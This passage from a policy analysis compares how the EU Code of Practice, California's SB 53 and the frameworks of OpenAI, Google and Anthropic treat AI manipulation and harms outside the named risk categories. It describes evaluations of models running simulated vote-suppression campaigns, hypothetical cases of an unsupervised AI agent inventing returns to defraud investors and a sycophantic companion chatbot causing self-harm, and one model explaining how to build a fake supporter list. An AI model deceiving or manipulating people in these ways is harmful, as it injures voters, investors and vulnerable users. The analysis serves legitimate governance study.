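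| Target | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None in the main phrase; the public in the examples | Drops decision-makers |
| Means | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns | Replaces techniques with types of operation |
| Role of the model | Significantly enhances these abilities | People use its capabilities to conduct campaigns | Moves from ability to use |
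| Circumstances | Many turns of conversation; influence that people cannot detect | Not mentioned | Drops both |
| What is at stake | Democratic processes and fundamental rights | Democratic processes | Drops fundamental rights and protected characteristics |

Read alone, OpenAI's main phrase, "the strategic distortion of human behavior", is broader than the Code's because it sets no minimum for the size or importance of the target. Its wording covers the central banker. But all of OpenAI's examples concern campaigns aimed at the public, so an employee using them as a checklist would probably not think to test whether a model can win one official's trust.

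The shift from what a model can do to how people use it matters more. The Code's wording naturally leads to testing how persuasive or deceptive a model is. OpenAI's wording leads to looking for people who use the model to run campaigns, which is also how OpenAI prefers to address the risk.

The rewording does not reduce OpenAI's obligations, because the Code's definition applies to every signatory. The fuller framework OpenAI keeps for the AI Office may also follow the Code more closely.

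### How the companies' positions changed

Google was the first of the three to adopt a threshold. On 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code became final, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They presented it as a product of Google's own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and did not mention the Code. In April 2026 Google kept the level, still labelled "exploratory", but set no Tracked Capability Level for less extreme harm from manipulation.

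OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and brought the subject back on 28 May 2026, as a category in its compliance framework. OpenAI set tiers for the other three categories but not for this one. In their place, it writes that "this risk tier" needs further research and may change substantially. The sentence closely resembles a caveat attached to an actual threshold in Google's framework. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make the thresholds in its safety framework "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable". That advice covers all of OpenAI's categories but applies most obviously to manipulation.

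Anthropic's treatment of manipulation is harder to trace. In May 2025 its voluntary policy left out persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood". By 28 August, after the Code was published, Anthropic still listed thresholds only for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, and said it studied election integrity separately. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which Anthropic published in December, did not list manipulation among the risks covered. The company's transparency page of 23 July 2026 repeats that list almost word for word and adds "and harmful manipulation" at the end.

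Anthropic may have added harmful manipulation to the framework after December, or the framework may have included it from the start and the announcement may have omitted it because SB 53 does not cover it. A later addition seems more likely. The December list described what the whole framework covered, and Anthropic wrote that the framework also served "other regulatory requirements", so there was no obvious reason to leave out a category that the Code makes mandatory. But this is an inference, and Anthropic mentions no revision on the July page and still dates the framework to December 2025. The framework's change log should show whether the category was added later, because the Code requires signatories to record how, why and when they update their frameworks.

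If Anthropic added the category, it probably did so by June 2026. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a secondary compilation and so weak evidence, reports that Claude Mythos 5, released that month, did not reach "Tier 2 harmful manipulation". The two tiers were in place by 1 September, when Anthropic described them in the system card for Mythos 5.1. The voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

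### The thresholds that exist

| Company and document | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | Tier 1 | Automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that normally needs several sophisticated actors |
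| Anthropic, compliance framework | Tier 2 | Run a deceptive, systematically targeted operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build and exploit trust, and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | None | – |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | None | – |
| Meta and xAI, 2025 frameworks | None; manipulation was not a category | – |

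Google's threshold is narrower than the Code's definition. It requires a change in beliefs "and" behaviour, where the Code accepts either. A campaign that convinced millions of people that an election had been rigged would therefore not clearly meet the threshold until those people acted on the belief. The change must also come about "over the course of interactions with the model", and someone who only reads articles that a model wrote for a fake news site has not interacted with the model.

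Google doesn't list the high-stakes contexts it has in mind, or explain how to judge "severe scale" when the damage is a distorted election and nobody is hurt. It recommends the same protection against theft as for its cyber level, and considers costlier security unjustified because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That is plausible for a gradual shift in public opinion, but less so for a campaign in the last week before a vote, when defenders may not have time to respond.

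Anthropic's Tier 1 measures how much of a campaign's work the model takes over. The percentages in the tiers make them look more measurable, but a model could automate 60% of the steps even if nobody believed its posts. An exceptionally persuasive model that needed a person to manage its accounts might not reach Tier 1. The Code's definition covers that model because it significantly enhances someone's ability to persuade. Tier 2 includes effects on people, so it is closer to the Code's definition but much harder to test.

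### Can anyone measure manipulation?

A developer can test whether a model is able to run a campaign, whether it changes people's minds, and whether it refuses to take part. Each test leaves out something the others measure.

Anthropic introduced a test of the first kind with Claude Mythos Preview, earlier in 2026. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that model's system card, Anthropic gave its models simulated social media tools and asked them to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in another. To measure ability, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of each model, with reduced training to refuse harmful requests. Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5% of the 70 success criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the other. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human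 direction for most steps, and external evaluators agreed.

The company later revised the test. The model now runs a campaign lasting several simulated weeks, while the platforms ban accounts and limit how often it can post. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Suppressing votes (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
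|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored about 90% of the maximum in both scenarios, which is within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic nevertheless called the result "inconclusive", for two reasons. The test appears saturated, meaning the model performs at or near the highest level the test can measure. The targets were also users simulated by Claude, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs afterwards.

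The use of simulated users is a good reason to doubt the test results, because nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to influence than people, and a model might be unusually good at persuading copies of a related model. Saturation is a much weaker reason. A model that reaches the top of a scale may be far above the threshold as easily as just below it, so saturation is a reason to build a harder test and to be cautious until then.

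Leaving open whether the model has reached Tier 2 may make little practical difference, because Anthropic releases the model with its full training to refuse such work. But the Code requires a safety margin for the limitations of tests, and a signatory would normally apply that margin by assuming the higher tier. Treating Tier 2 as reached would also have created more work for Anthropic, which would have had to define a third tier because the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached.

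In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much conversations with AI models changed people's political opinions. Their three experiments covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

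These experiments show that researchers can measure persuasion precisely enough to compare models and methods. They also suggest that the Code's emphasis on personalised targeting may be misplaced, at least for short political conversations. They are less informative about manipulation, because a change of opinion doesn't reveal whether the person heard a good argument or a misleading one. Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy as one sign of manipulation, but a campaign can mislead people without stating anything false. The effects may also be smaller outside a study, because participants pay closer attention than someone scrolling past a post.

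The most realistic experiments, such as trying to stop real voters from voting, would be unethical. A company therefore has to combine simulated campaigns, which include the operational work, with experiments on real people that use harmless topics. Neither method covers a deception that continues for months.

The third kind of test measures refusal. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 300 election-related prompts that break its usage rules and 300 that don't. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the first group and refused none of the second. In longer conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one, the user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of invented supporters, and the model kept declining but described how someone could construct such a list. These results matter for deciding whether a release is safe, but they can't be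 used to assign a model to a capability tier, because a model that refuses to manipulate people may still be very good at it.

### OpenAI's argument for monitoring

OpenAI writes that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating models beforehand. It says it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess these risks. It currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for its other three categories but not for manipulation.

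This argument's strongest point is that manipulation depends heavily on circumstances a laboratory can't reproduce. A persuasive paragraph does little harm by itself but becomes dangerous when someone posts 50,000 variations from accounts that appear to belong to different people. A company can detect that pattern only once the model is in use. The individual requests may look innocent, since legitimate campaigns also want short, emotional messages for particular groups of voters. OpenAI also has relevant experience, and the Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI's regular reports on disrupting malicious use among the company's strengths.

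Anthropic's results lend some further support to OpenAI's position. Anthropic defined tiers, built a test and revised it, but still could not decide whether its model had crossed the higher tier.

OpenAI's approach nevertheless conflicts with the Code's text. Measure 4.1 requires measurable capability tiers for the four specified risks and allows no substitute. For every identified risk, the Code also requires model evaluations, an estimate of probability and severity, and monitoring after release. A signatory therefore can't use monitoring to replace the tiers, the evaluations or the estimate.

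OpenAI could point to the Code's recitals, which allow for innovation. The Code states that if a signatory can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance. But to demonstrate that monitoring works as well as testing, OpenAI would need to know how much manipulation it misses, and it can't count campaigns it hasn't detected. Under another recital, precaution is particularly important where science does not yet permit a complete assessment. That describes manipulation well, so the immaturity of the field is a poor reason for having no tier.

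Relying on monitoring also has practical problems. It detects a campaign only after it has begun, and an election is hard to rerun. It doesn't work on a model that has been stolen or that its developer has released for anyone to download. It is weak against someone who uses several companies' models, since each company sees only part of the operation. In the central banker's case, the company might see only one user asking for help with a few dozen friendly letters.

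OpenAI seems right about safeguards but wrong about what that implies for assessment. Even if monitoring is the best protection, a company needs some idea of a model's abilities to decide how much monitoring the model needs and whether to release it. OpenAI could meet the requirement with a provisional tier, as Google did, and pair it with experiments on human participants. The tier would probably be crude, but the Code lets tiers combine capabilities with other measures, so OpenAI could include evidence from its monitoring.

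Now that the AI Office's enforcement powers apply, it could ask OpenAI for such a tier. The same requirement could also cause trouble for Google and Anthropic, because it is doubtful whether either company's existing tier is fully "measurable". Google's threshold depends on "severe scale", which Google doesn't define, and Anthropic's Tier 2 depends on effects that Anthropic's own test doesn't measure.

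### An election campaign under both laws

Suppose a group uses a model to run 30,000 fake accounts that talk with five million voters in the three weeks before a national election. The accounts tell some voters that their polling place has moved, and spend weeks befriending others before persuading them that voting is pointless. About 100,000 people stay home, and the losing candidate would have won with their votes. Nobody is hurt or loses property.

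The risk of a campaign in which a model deceives voters is not a catastrophic risk under California's definition, however likely it is. Such a campaign meets neither threshold for harm, and deceiving voters is not listed conduct. If riots over the election result killed 60 people, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the risk would still not qualify because the model's conduct is not on the list.

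The campaign closely fits the Code's description of harmful manipulation. It strategically distorts the behaviour of a large population through deception and personal targeting over many turns of conversation, and the voters don't know they are talking to a machine. A signatory must assess this risk before release and decide whether it is acceptable.

The companies' documents would produce different responses. The campaign matches OpenAI's phrase "election interference", but OpenAI has no tier for this risk, so its response would depend entirely on monitoring. The case closely resembles Anthropic's voting scenario, and a model that could run the whole campaign with very little human direction would probably be at Tier 2. The voters interacted with the model and changed their behaviour, so under Google's framework the remaining question is whether a wrongly decided election counts as harm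 "at severe scale". It seems that it should, because the threshold would otherwise have no clear purpose.

### An investment fraud under both laws

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to raise money for a new fund and then stops paying attention. The agent invents a record of high returns and creates fake customers to vouch for it. In a single weekend offering, it persuades 150,000 people to invest an average of $8,000 each, and they lose all of it, a total of $1.2 billion.

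This case qualifies in California if the 150,000 payments count as one incident, and there is a strong argument that they do, because they came from a single offer over one weekend. SB 53's list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense", which broadly means obtaining property through a deliberate lie. The loss here is money, which is property, and the agent acted with no meaningful human oversight. A foreseeable and material risk of such a fraud is therefore a catastrophic risk.

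The Code's definition of harmful manipulation also seems to cover the fraud. The agent distorted the behaviour of a large population through deception, and the definition does not require a political purpose. A signatory might argue that the appendix is mainly about democracy and rights, but it would then have to consider the fraud in the open search, where "economic security" is one of the examples. If the agent's user had forbidden it to lie, the signatory would also have to consider loss of control.

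OpenAI would classify this fraud in yet another way, because its compliance framework places theft by an autonomous model under loss of control and its examples of manipulation include no financial deception. The framework also shortens the act's wording to "theft", leaving out false pretense. This probably makes no legal difference, since California treats theft by false pretense as theft, but someone deciding what to test could easily take "theft" to mean breaking into accounts and overlook an agent that talks people into paying.

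| | Election campaign | Fraud by an unsupervised agent | The same fraud, directed by criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm pass a California threshold? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the conduct on California's list? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the risk catastrophic under SB 53? | No | Yes, if it is one incident | No |
| Does the Code's manipulation category cover it? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Where does OpenAI place it? | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | No obvious category |

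In the last column, criminals supervise the agent and approve its lies, but nothing else changes. The victims still lose $1.2 billion, but the fraud is no longer conduct listed in California's definition. OpenAI's wording on theft no longer applies either, because it is limited to "autonomous conduct", and the fraud is a poor match for OpenAI's examples of manipulation. The Code's definition still applies because it covers models that enable people to be deceived on a large scale, whether or not anyone is supervising them.

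## Harms that fall outside the categories

A model can do serious and widespread damage without helping anyone build a CBRN weapon, attacking a computer network, escaping control or manipulating the public. Signatories of the Code must look for such harms in the open search, though they keep only the risks they judge systemic. SB 53 has no equivalent search. The categories omit these harms for different reasons, and some omissions would be much easier to fix than others.

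### Why the laws leave these harms out

Some harm is too spread out to count under California's definition. If conversations with a chatbot worsen the depression of thousands of users over a year, the cases can't be added together, because the definition requires the harm to come from a single incident. The Code has no such condition, and it includes public mental health among the examples that signatories must draw on (Samwald et al.).

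Harm to people's rights may involve no injury or property loss. An employer's screening tool built on a frontier model might rank older applicants lower and deny 80,000 of them an interview. A job someone never had isn't property, so the harm meets neither of California's thresholds. The same is true if a police force uses a model to track everyone who attended a protest. SB 53 does require developers to publish any generally applicable restrictions on how people may use a model, according to the text in AGORA. A company that bans surveillance for all users must disclose the ban but need not assess how good the model is at surveillance. The EU Code's examples include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

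SB 53 also omits most violence that people direct themselves and carry out with conventional weapons. Suppose a group follows a model's expert advice to attack a stadium with drones carrying ordinary explosives, and 300 people die. That is six times California's threshold in a single incident. But the explosives are not a CBRN weapon, people directed the attack, and the model did what its users asked, so its conduct is not on the act's list. This is the hardest of California's omissions to defend. The act already excludes models that contribute nothing material, so the fact that people have always been able to make bombs without AI does little to justify it.

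In the EU, the open search could include the stadium attack as a risk to public security. The Code's list of dangerous capabilities includes "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" alongside CBRN, although none of the four named risks covers those other capabilities.

California's exclusion for lawful federal activity matters mainly for cyber operations. If a federal agency lawfully sent an unsupervised AI agent to attack a foreign power grid, and the agent destroyed $3 billion of equipment, the risk would count as catastrophic without the exclusion. Strikes by an autonomous weapon would usually fall outside the definition anyway, because lawful killing in war is not murder. Surveillance would also fall outside it, because it injures no one.

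The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption covers systems, not the general-purpose models behind them, so a signatory could still consider government surveillance in its open search. Companies may deal with such uses through contracts. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was challenging that decision in court by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

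Slow structural harm, such as mass unemployment or a few companies gaining control of much of the economy, does not happen in a single incident and usually damages no property. The Code lists economic security and concentration of power as examples. Anthropic and Google also mention structural harm, but only in connection with automated research. Anthropic applies its threshold to research in fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics and weapons. Google refers to "structural risks" as one way a model's research abilities could lead to severe harm. A model that put millions of office workers out of work without speeding up research would not reach either company's threshold.

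| Why the harm is left out | Example | Does SB 53 cover it? | Could the Code's open search reach it? | Do Anthropic, OpenAI or Google name it in their frameworks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds up over many small incidents | Worse mental health among users | No | Yes | No |
| It affects rights, not bodies or property | Discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy | No | Yes | No |
| People direct it, without CBRN weapons | A drone attack with explosives | No, unless the model evades control | Probably, as a risk to public security | No |
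| It comes from lawful government use | A federal cyber operation | No, if the government is federal | Partly, because of the exemption for military and security systems | No |
| It is slow and structural | Concentration of power, mass job losses | No | Yes | Anthropic and Google, only in connection with automated research |

Even if the open search covers a harm, the harm must still be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination often fails this test. Concentration of power is more likely to pass it, because a company or government would probably need the most capable models to gain that kind of advantage.

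### A companion chatbot with 600 victims

The figures in this case are invented. A developer adds a companion mode to a frontier model with 300 million users, and 2% of them, or 6 million people, come to rely on it for emotional support. The model remembers months of conversation and tends to agree with whatever a distressed person says. Over a year, it causes one suicide attempt or similarly serious injury for every 10,000 people who rely on it. That makes 600 victims, 60 of whom die.

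The total is about twelve times California's threshold, but each person was hurt in separate conversations, so the largest incident has one victim. The risk would probably fall outside the definition even if 60 members of an online group harmed themselves on the same night at the model's urging, because California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder and the act does not list it.

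If 30% of the users live in the EU, 180 of the victims are there, including 18 of the dead. The signatory's open search should find this risk under public mental health. The signatory then has to decide whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, which depends on how an older model would have performed.

| Rate of serious injury with an older model | Victims the older model would have caused | Additional victims with the new model | Is the risk specific to advanced capabilities? |
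|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 540 | Probably |
| 1 in 12,000 | 500 | 100 | Doubtful |

With the higher rate, the signatory could argue that weaker models pose essentially the same risk and drop the risk from the list, even though the new model would still have hurt 100 more people than the old one. The Code doesn't specify how much of a risk must depend on advanced capabilities, so two companies could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same figures.

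The other requirements are easier to meet. Eighteen deaths and 162 serious injuries are negative effects on public health, although a company could dispute whether they are "significant". The harm can spread through the value chain if other companies build companion apps on the model.

Once the signatory accepts that the risk is systemic, it must decide how much of it is acceptable. It might set a limit of one additional serious injury per 100,000 people who rely on the model, which would be 18 a year in the EU. The actual figure is 180, so the signatory would need safeguards that prevent 90% of the injuries before it could release the model. A signatory that set its limit at 20 per 100,000 could release the model unchanged.

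The developer would also struggle to measure the rate before release. In a year-long trial with 10,000 people who relied on the model, it would expect one additional injury, which it could not distinguish from chance. It would have to test for warning signs, such as whether the model discourages people from seeking help, and rely on monitoring after release for the rest.

A signatory that dropped the risk might still have to report the deaths. The Code sets a ten-day deadline for reporting a death, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules. The 18 deaths in the EU could lead to 18 reports if the signatory learned of them. California would normally receive none, because the deaths did not come from a catastrophic risk or loss of control.

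### Do companies use the open search?

Companies publish little about what they find in their open searches. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments. It then lists the categories its compliance framework "currently addresses", which are the four the Code already makes mandatory.

OpenAI's list is some evidence that the company had not identified a fifth systemic risk by May 2026. A signatory's full framework must describe its criteria for accepting systemic risks, so a fifth risk ought to appear there. OpenAI's public document is a summary and could have left it out, though that would be a strange omission. The list does not prove that OpenAI skipped the search for other risks, since a search that found none would produce the same list.

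Google's description is closer to the Code's procedure. Google identifies potential risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which could be significant or severe, using its internal lists of risks and outside research. It also promises to keep assessing whether such risks may arise in other areas. But it names only CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment, and it attributes the choice to "early research". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) noted the same explanation in the previous version and found no formal method behind it.

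Google also selects risks differently from the Code. It asks whether the harm could be significant or severe, and leaves other risks to its general safety practices. A widespread loss of privacy could affect fundamental rights enough to be systemic under the Code without seeming severe to someone used to assessing weapons.

Anthropic is more open about leaving these harms out of its voluntary safety policy. It writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. In its descriptions of its compliance framework, Anthropic names only the Code's four risks and AI sabotage, which the Code includes under loss of control. Anthropic tests for some of the omitted harms, such as political slant, and publishes the results, but testing for a harm doesn't determine whether it is a systemic risk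 or how much of it is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute also looked for ways companies might discover unknown risks. It found that the 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI included adversarial testing and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. These methods are good at finding ways around existing safeguards, but they are less likely to reveal a kind of harm that no safeguard was designed for, especially one that takes a year to appear.

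xAI's 2025 policy had no explicit process for finding unknown risks, though its broad heading of "malicious use" could have included the stadium attack. Meta had the most concrete process of the five companies, even though it did not sign the Code. It held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, then designed new assessments if they found any. But Meta considered only outcomes that were catastrophic and irreparable, which would exclude most discrimination.

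The frameworks that Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 both covered CBRN weapons and cyber operations. Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy, and Amazon's also covered automated AI research. Both frameworks predate the final Code, so they are poor evidence of whether either company now carries out the search.

A broader framework would not be hard to write. For example, METR's (2025) template for an imaginary developer defines systemic risks as those that could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

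The AI Office may know much more than the public, because it receives signatories' unredacted frameworks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the limits on publication greatly reduce public scrutiny.

Secrecy is harder to justify for these harms than for weapons. A detailed account of how a model could help make a virus might help an attacker, but very few criminals would benefit from a list of the mental-health and discrimination risks a company considered, with its reason for dropping each one. Doctors, trade unions and data-protection authorities also hold much of the relevant evidence, and they can't correct a company's judgement without seeing it. The Code requires summaries where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that signatories should publish such a list.

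### The argument for a short list

Defenders of short lists point out that other laws already cover many of these harms. Employment law prohibits discrimination, privacy law restricts surveillance, and injured users can sue. According to its recitals, the Code is one part of EU law, and other EU laws complement it. Some of these other laws also let victims bring their own claims, whereas only California's Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53.

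A short list also concentrates effort on the worst outcomes. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to evaluate most systemic risks. At that rate, four risks would take one team 80 business days. If the dozen or so further examples in the open search all turned out to be systemic, the total would rise to about 320. Several teams could work at once, but a company would still have to find the staff. In 2025, CSET cited a finding that fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A regulator might well want companies to test for those dangers properly before asking them to evaluate a dozen more risks.

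The argument that other laws already cover these harms is weaker for harm that builds up over many users. A family in the companion case could sue over one death, but only the developer has the data to notice that the model hurt 600 people. Most of these laws also apply after the harm or to the finished product, and do not require the developer to look for the problem before release. These laws also leave gaps in the EU, as CDT argued during the drafting.

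In the United States, the argument also depends on which state laws remain in force. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" ones. If Congress overrode state rules on biased hiring tools, for example, those rules would no longer be a reason to leave discrimination out of a safety law.

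Limited attention is a better argument for short lists, but it doesn't justify a narrow search for risks. Searching takes little effort, and only the risks a company keeps need weeks of evaluation. Short lists also influence which tests exist. Companies have spent years developing tests for biological weapons and far less time measuring emotional dependence or concentration of power. If a company then leaves those two risks off its list because nobody can measure them, they will probably stay unmeasured.

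European campaigners disagree about how far the final Code met their concerns. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) during the drafting, campaigners complained that the third draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis", without indicating where an investigation should start. ALLAI, a Dutch group that contributed to the drafting, welcomed the final text in its response, *GPAI Code of Practice*, for no longer treating risks to rights as secondary. That seems too generous, because the Code's signatories can still drop risks to rights, whereas they can't drop the four named risks.

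ALLAI is more critical of the Code letting companies decide which systemic risks are acceptable. It argues that none are, and that a company releasing a model despite such a risk should show how the model benefits the public. A ban on accepting any systemic risk would be unworkable, because the Code treats its four named risks as present in every model in scope. Requiring companies to explain the benefit is more practical. In the companion case, the developer would have to explain what benefit to the companion mode's other users could justify 18 deaths a year in the EU.

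### Proposals to redraw the list

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for frontier developers that would focus on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It chose these risks because it considered their harm severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. These rules differ from its 2025 federal proposal, which Anthropic described as covering serious risks, including CBRN harms and harms from "misaligned model autonomy".

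The table compares both proposals, and two state bills that CSIS examined, with SB 53.

| Proposal | Risks it names | What it adds to SB 53's list | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN; misaligned autonomy | Autonomous harm beyond the listed crimes | Cyberattacks as a named risk |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Biological weapons; cyber operations; loss of control; automated research | Automated research; cyberattacks that people direct | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model |
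| Michigan H.B. 4668 | CBRN; serious crimes and cyberattacks with little human control | Nothing | Loss of control |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | CBRN; serious crimes and cyberattacks with little human control; loss of control | Nothing | Nothing |

Unlike the Code, Anthropic's June list has a separate category for automated research, but it omits harmful manipulation and three of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has thresholds for chemical weapons, so on this point the law the company recommends is narrower than its own policy.

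Anthropic's June proposal also treats structural harm more narrowly than its voluntary policy does. The proposal covers automated research only where that research could "accelerate or amplify" the other three risks. A government that used AI to gain an overwhelming economic lead could therefore meet the voluntary policy's threshold but fall outside the proposed law.

The proposal's main text defines catastrophic risk by "significant death, injury, or damage", without a numerical threshold or a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. A footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's, which has both. A legislature that copied only the main text could count the harm to the 600 victims in the companion case as catastrophic. The developer would still not have to test for that harm, because the tests cover only the four listed risks.

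Anthropic dealt with job losses in a separate economic framework. According to The Next Web, the framework proposes capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, and leaves funding details for later. These are measures for governments, so a developer would not have to assess how many jobs its model might eliminate. Anthropic would also let states keep regulating child safety and consumer protection. Its short list is easier to defend as a result, because some of the laws meant to cover the omitted harms would remain in place.

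None of the state bills in the CSIS comparison covers cumulative, rights-based or structural harm. Michigan's bill also sets a higher threshold than California's, at 100 deaths. CSIS reports that the core elements of these bills are an inspiration for a possible federal law. A federal law that copied California's definition would have the same omissions, and Congress would probably be slower than the California Legislature to correct them.

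Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let an agency change which models and developers the law covers, and which incidents and parts of a safety framework companies must report. Anthropic recommends a yearly review of the criteria for covered developers and expects the list of risks to need changes too, but neither proposal expressly gives an agency the power to add a risk to that list.

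A small amendment would fix some of the omissions. California could cover the stadium attack by adding conventional weapons to the first item on its list of conduct. It would have to drop the single-incident condition and add a new kind of conduct to cover the companion chatbot. Discrimination and surveillance would be harder still to cover, because the Legislature would need a way to measure serious harm that does not depend on injuries or property damage.
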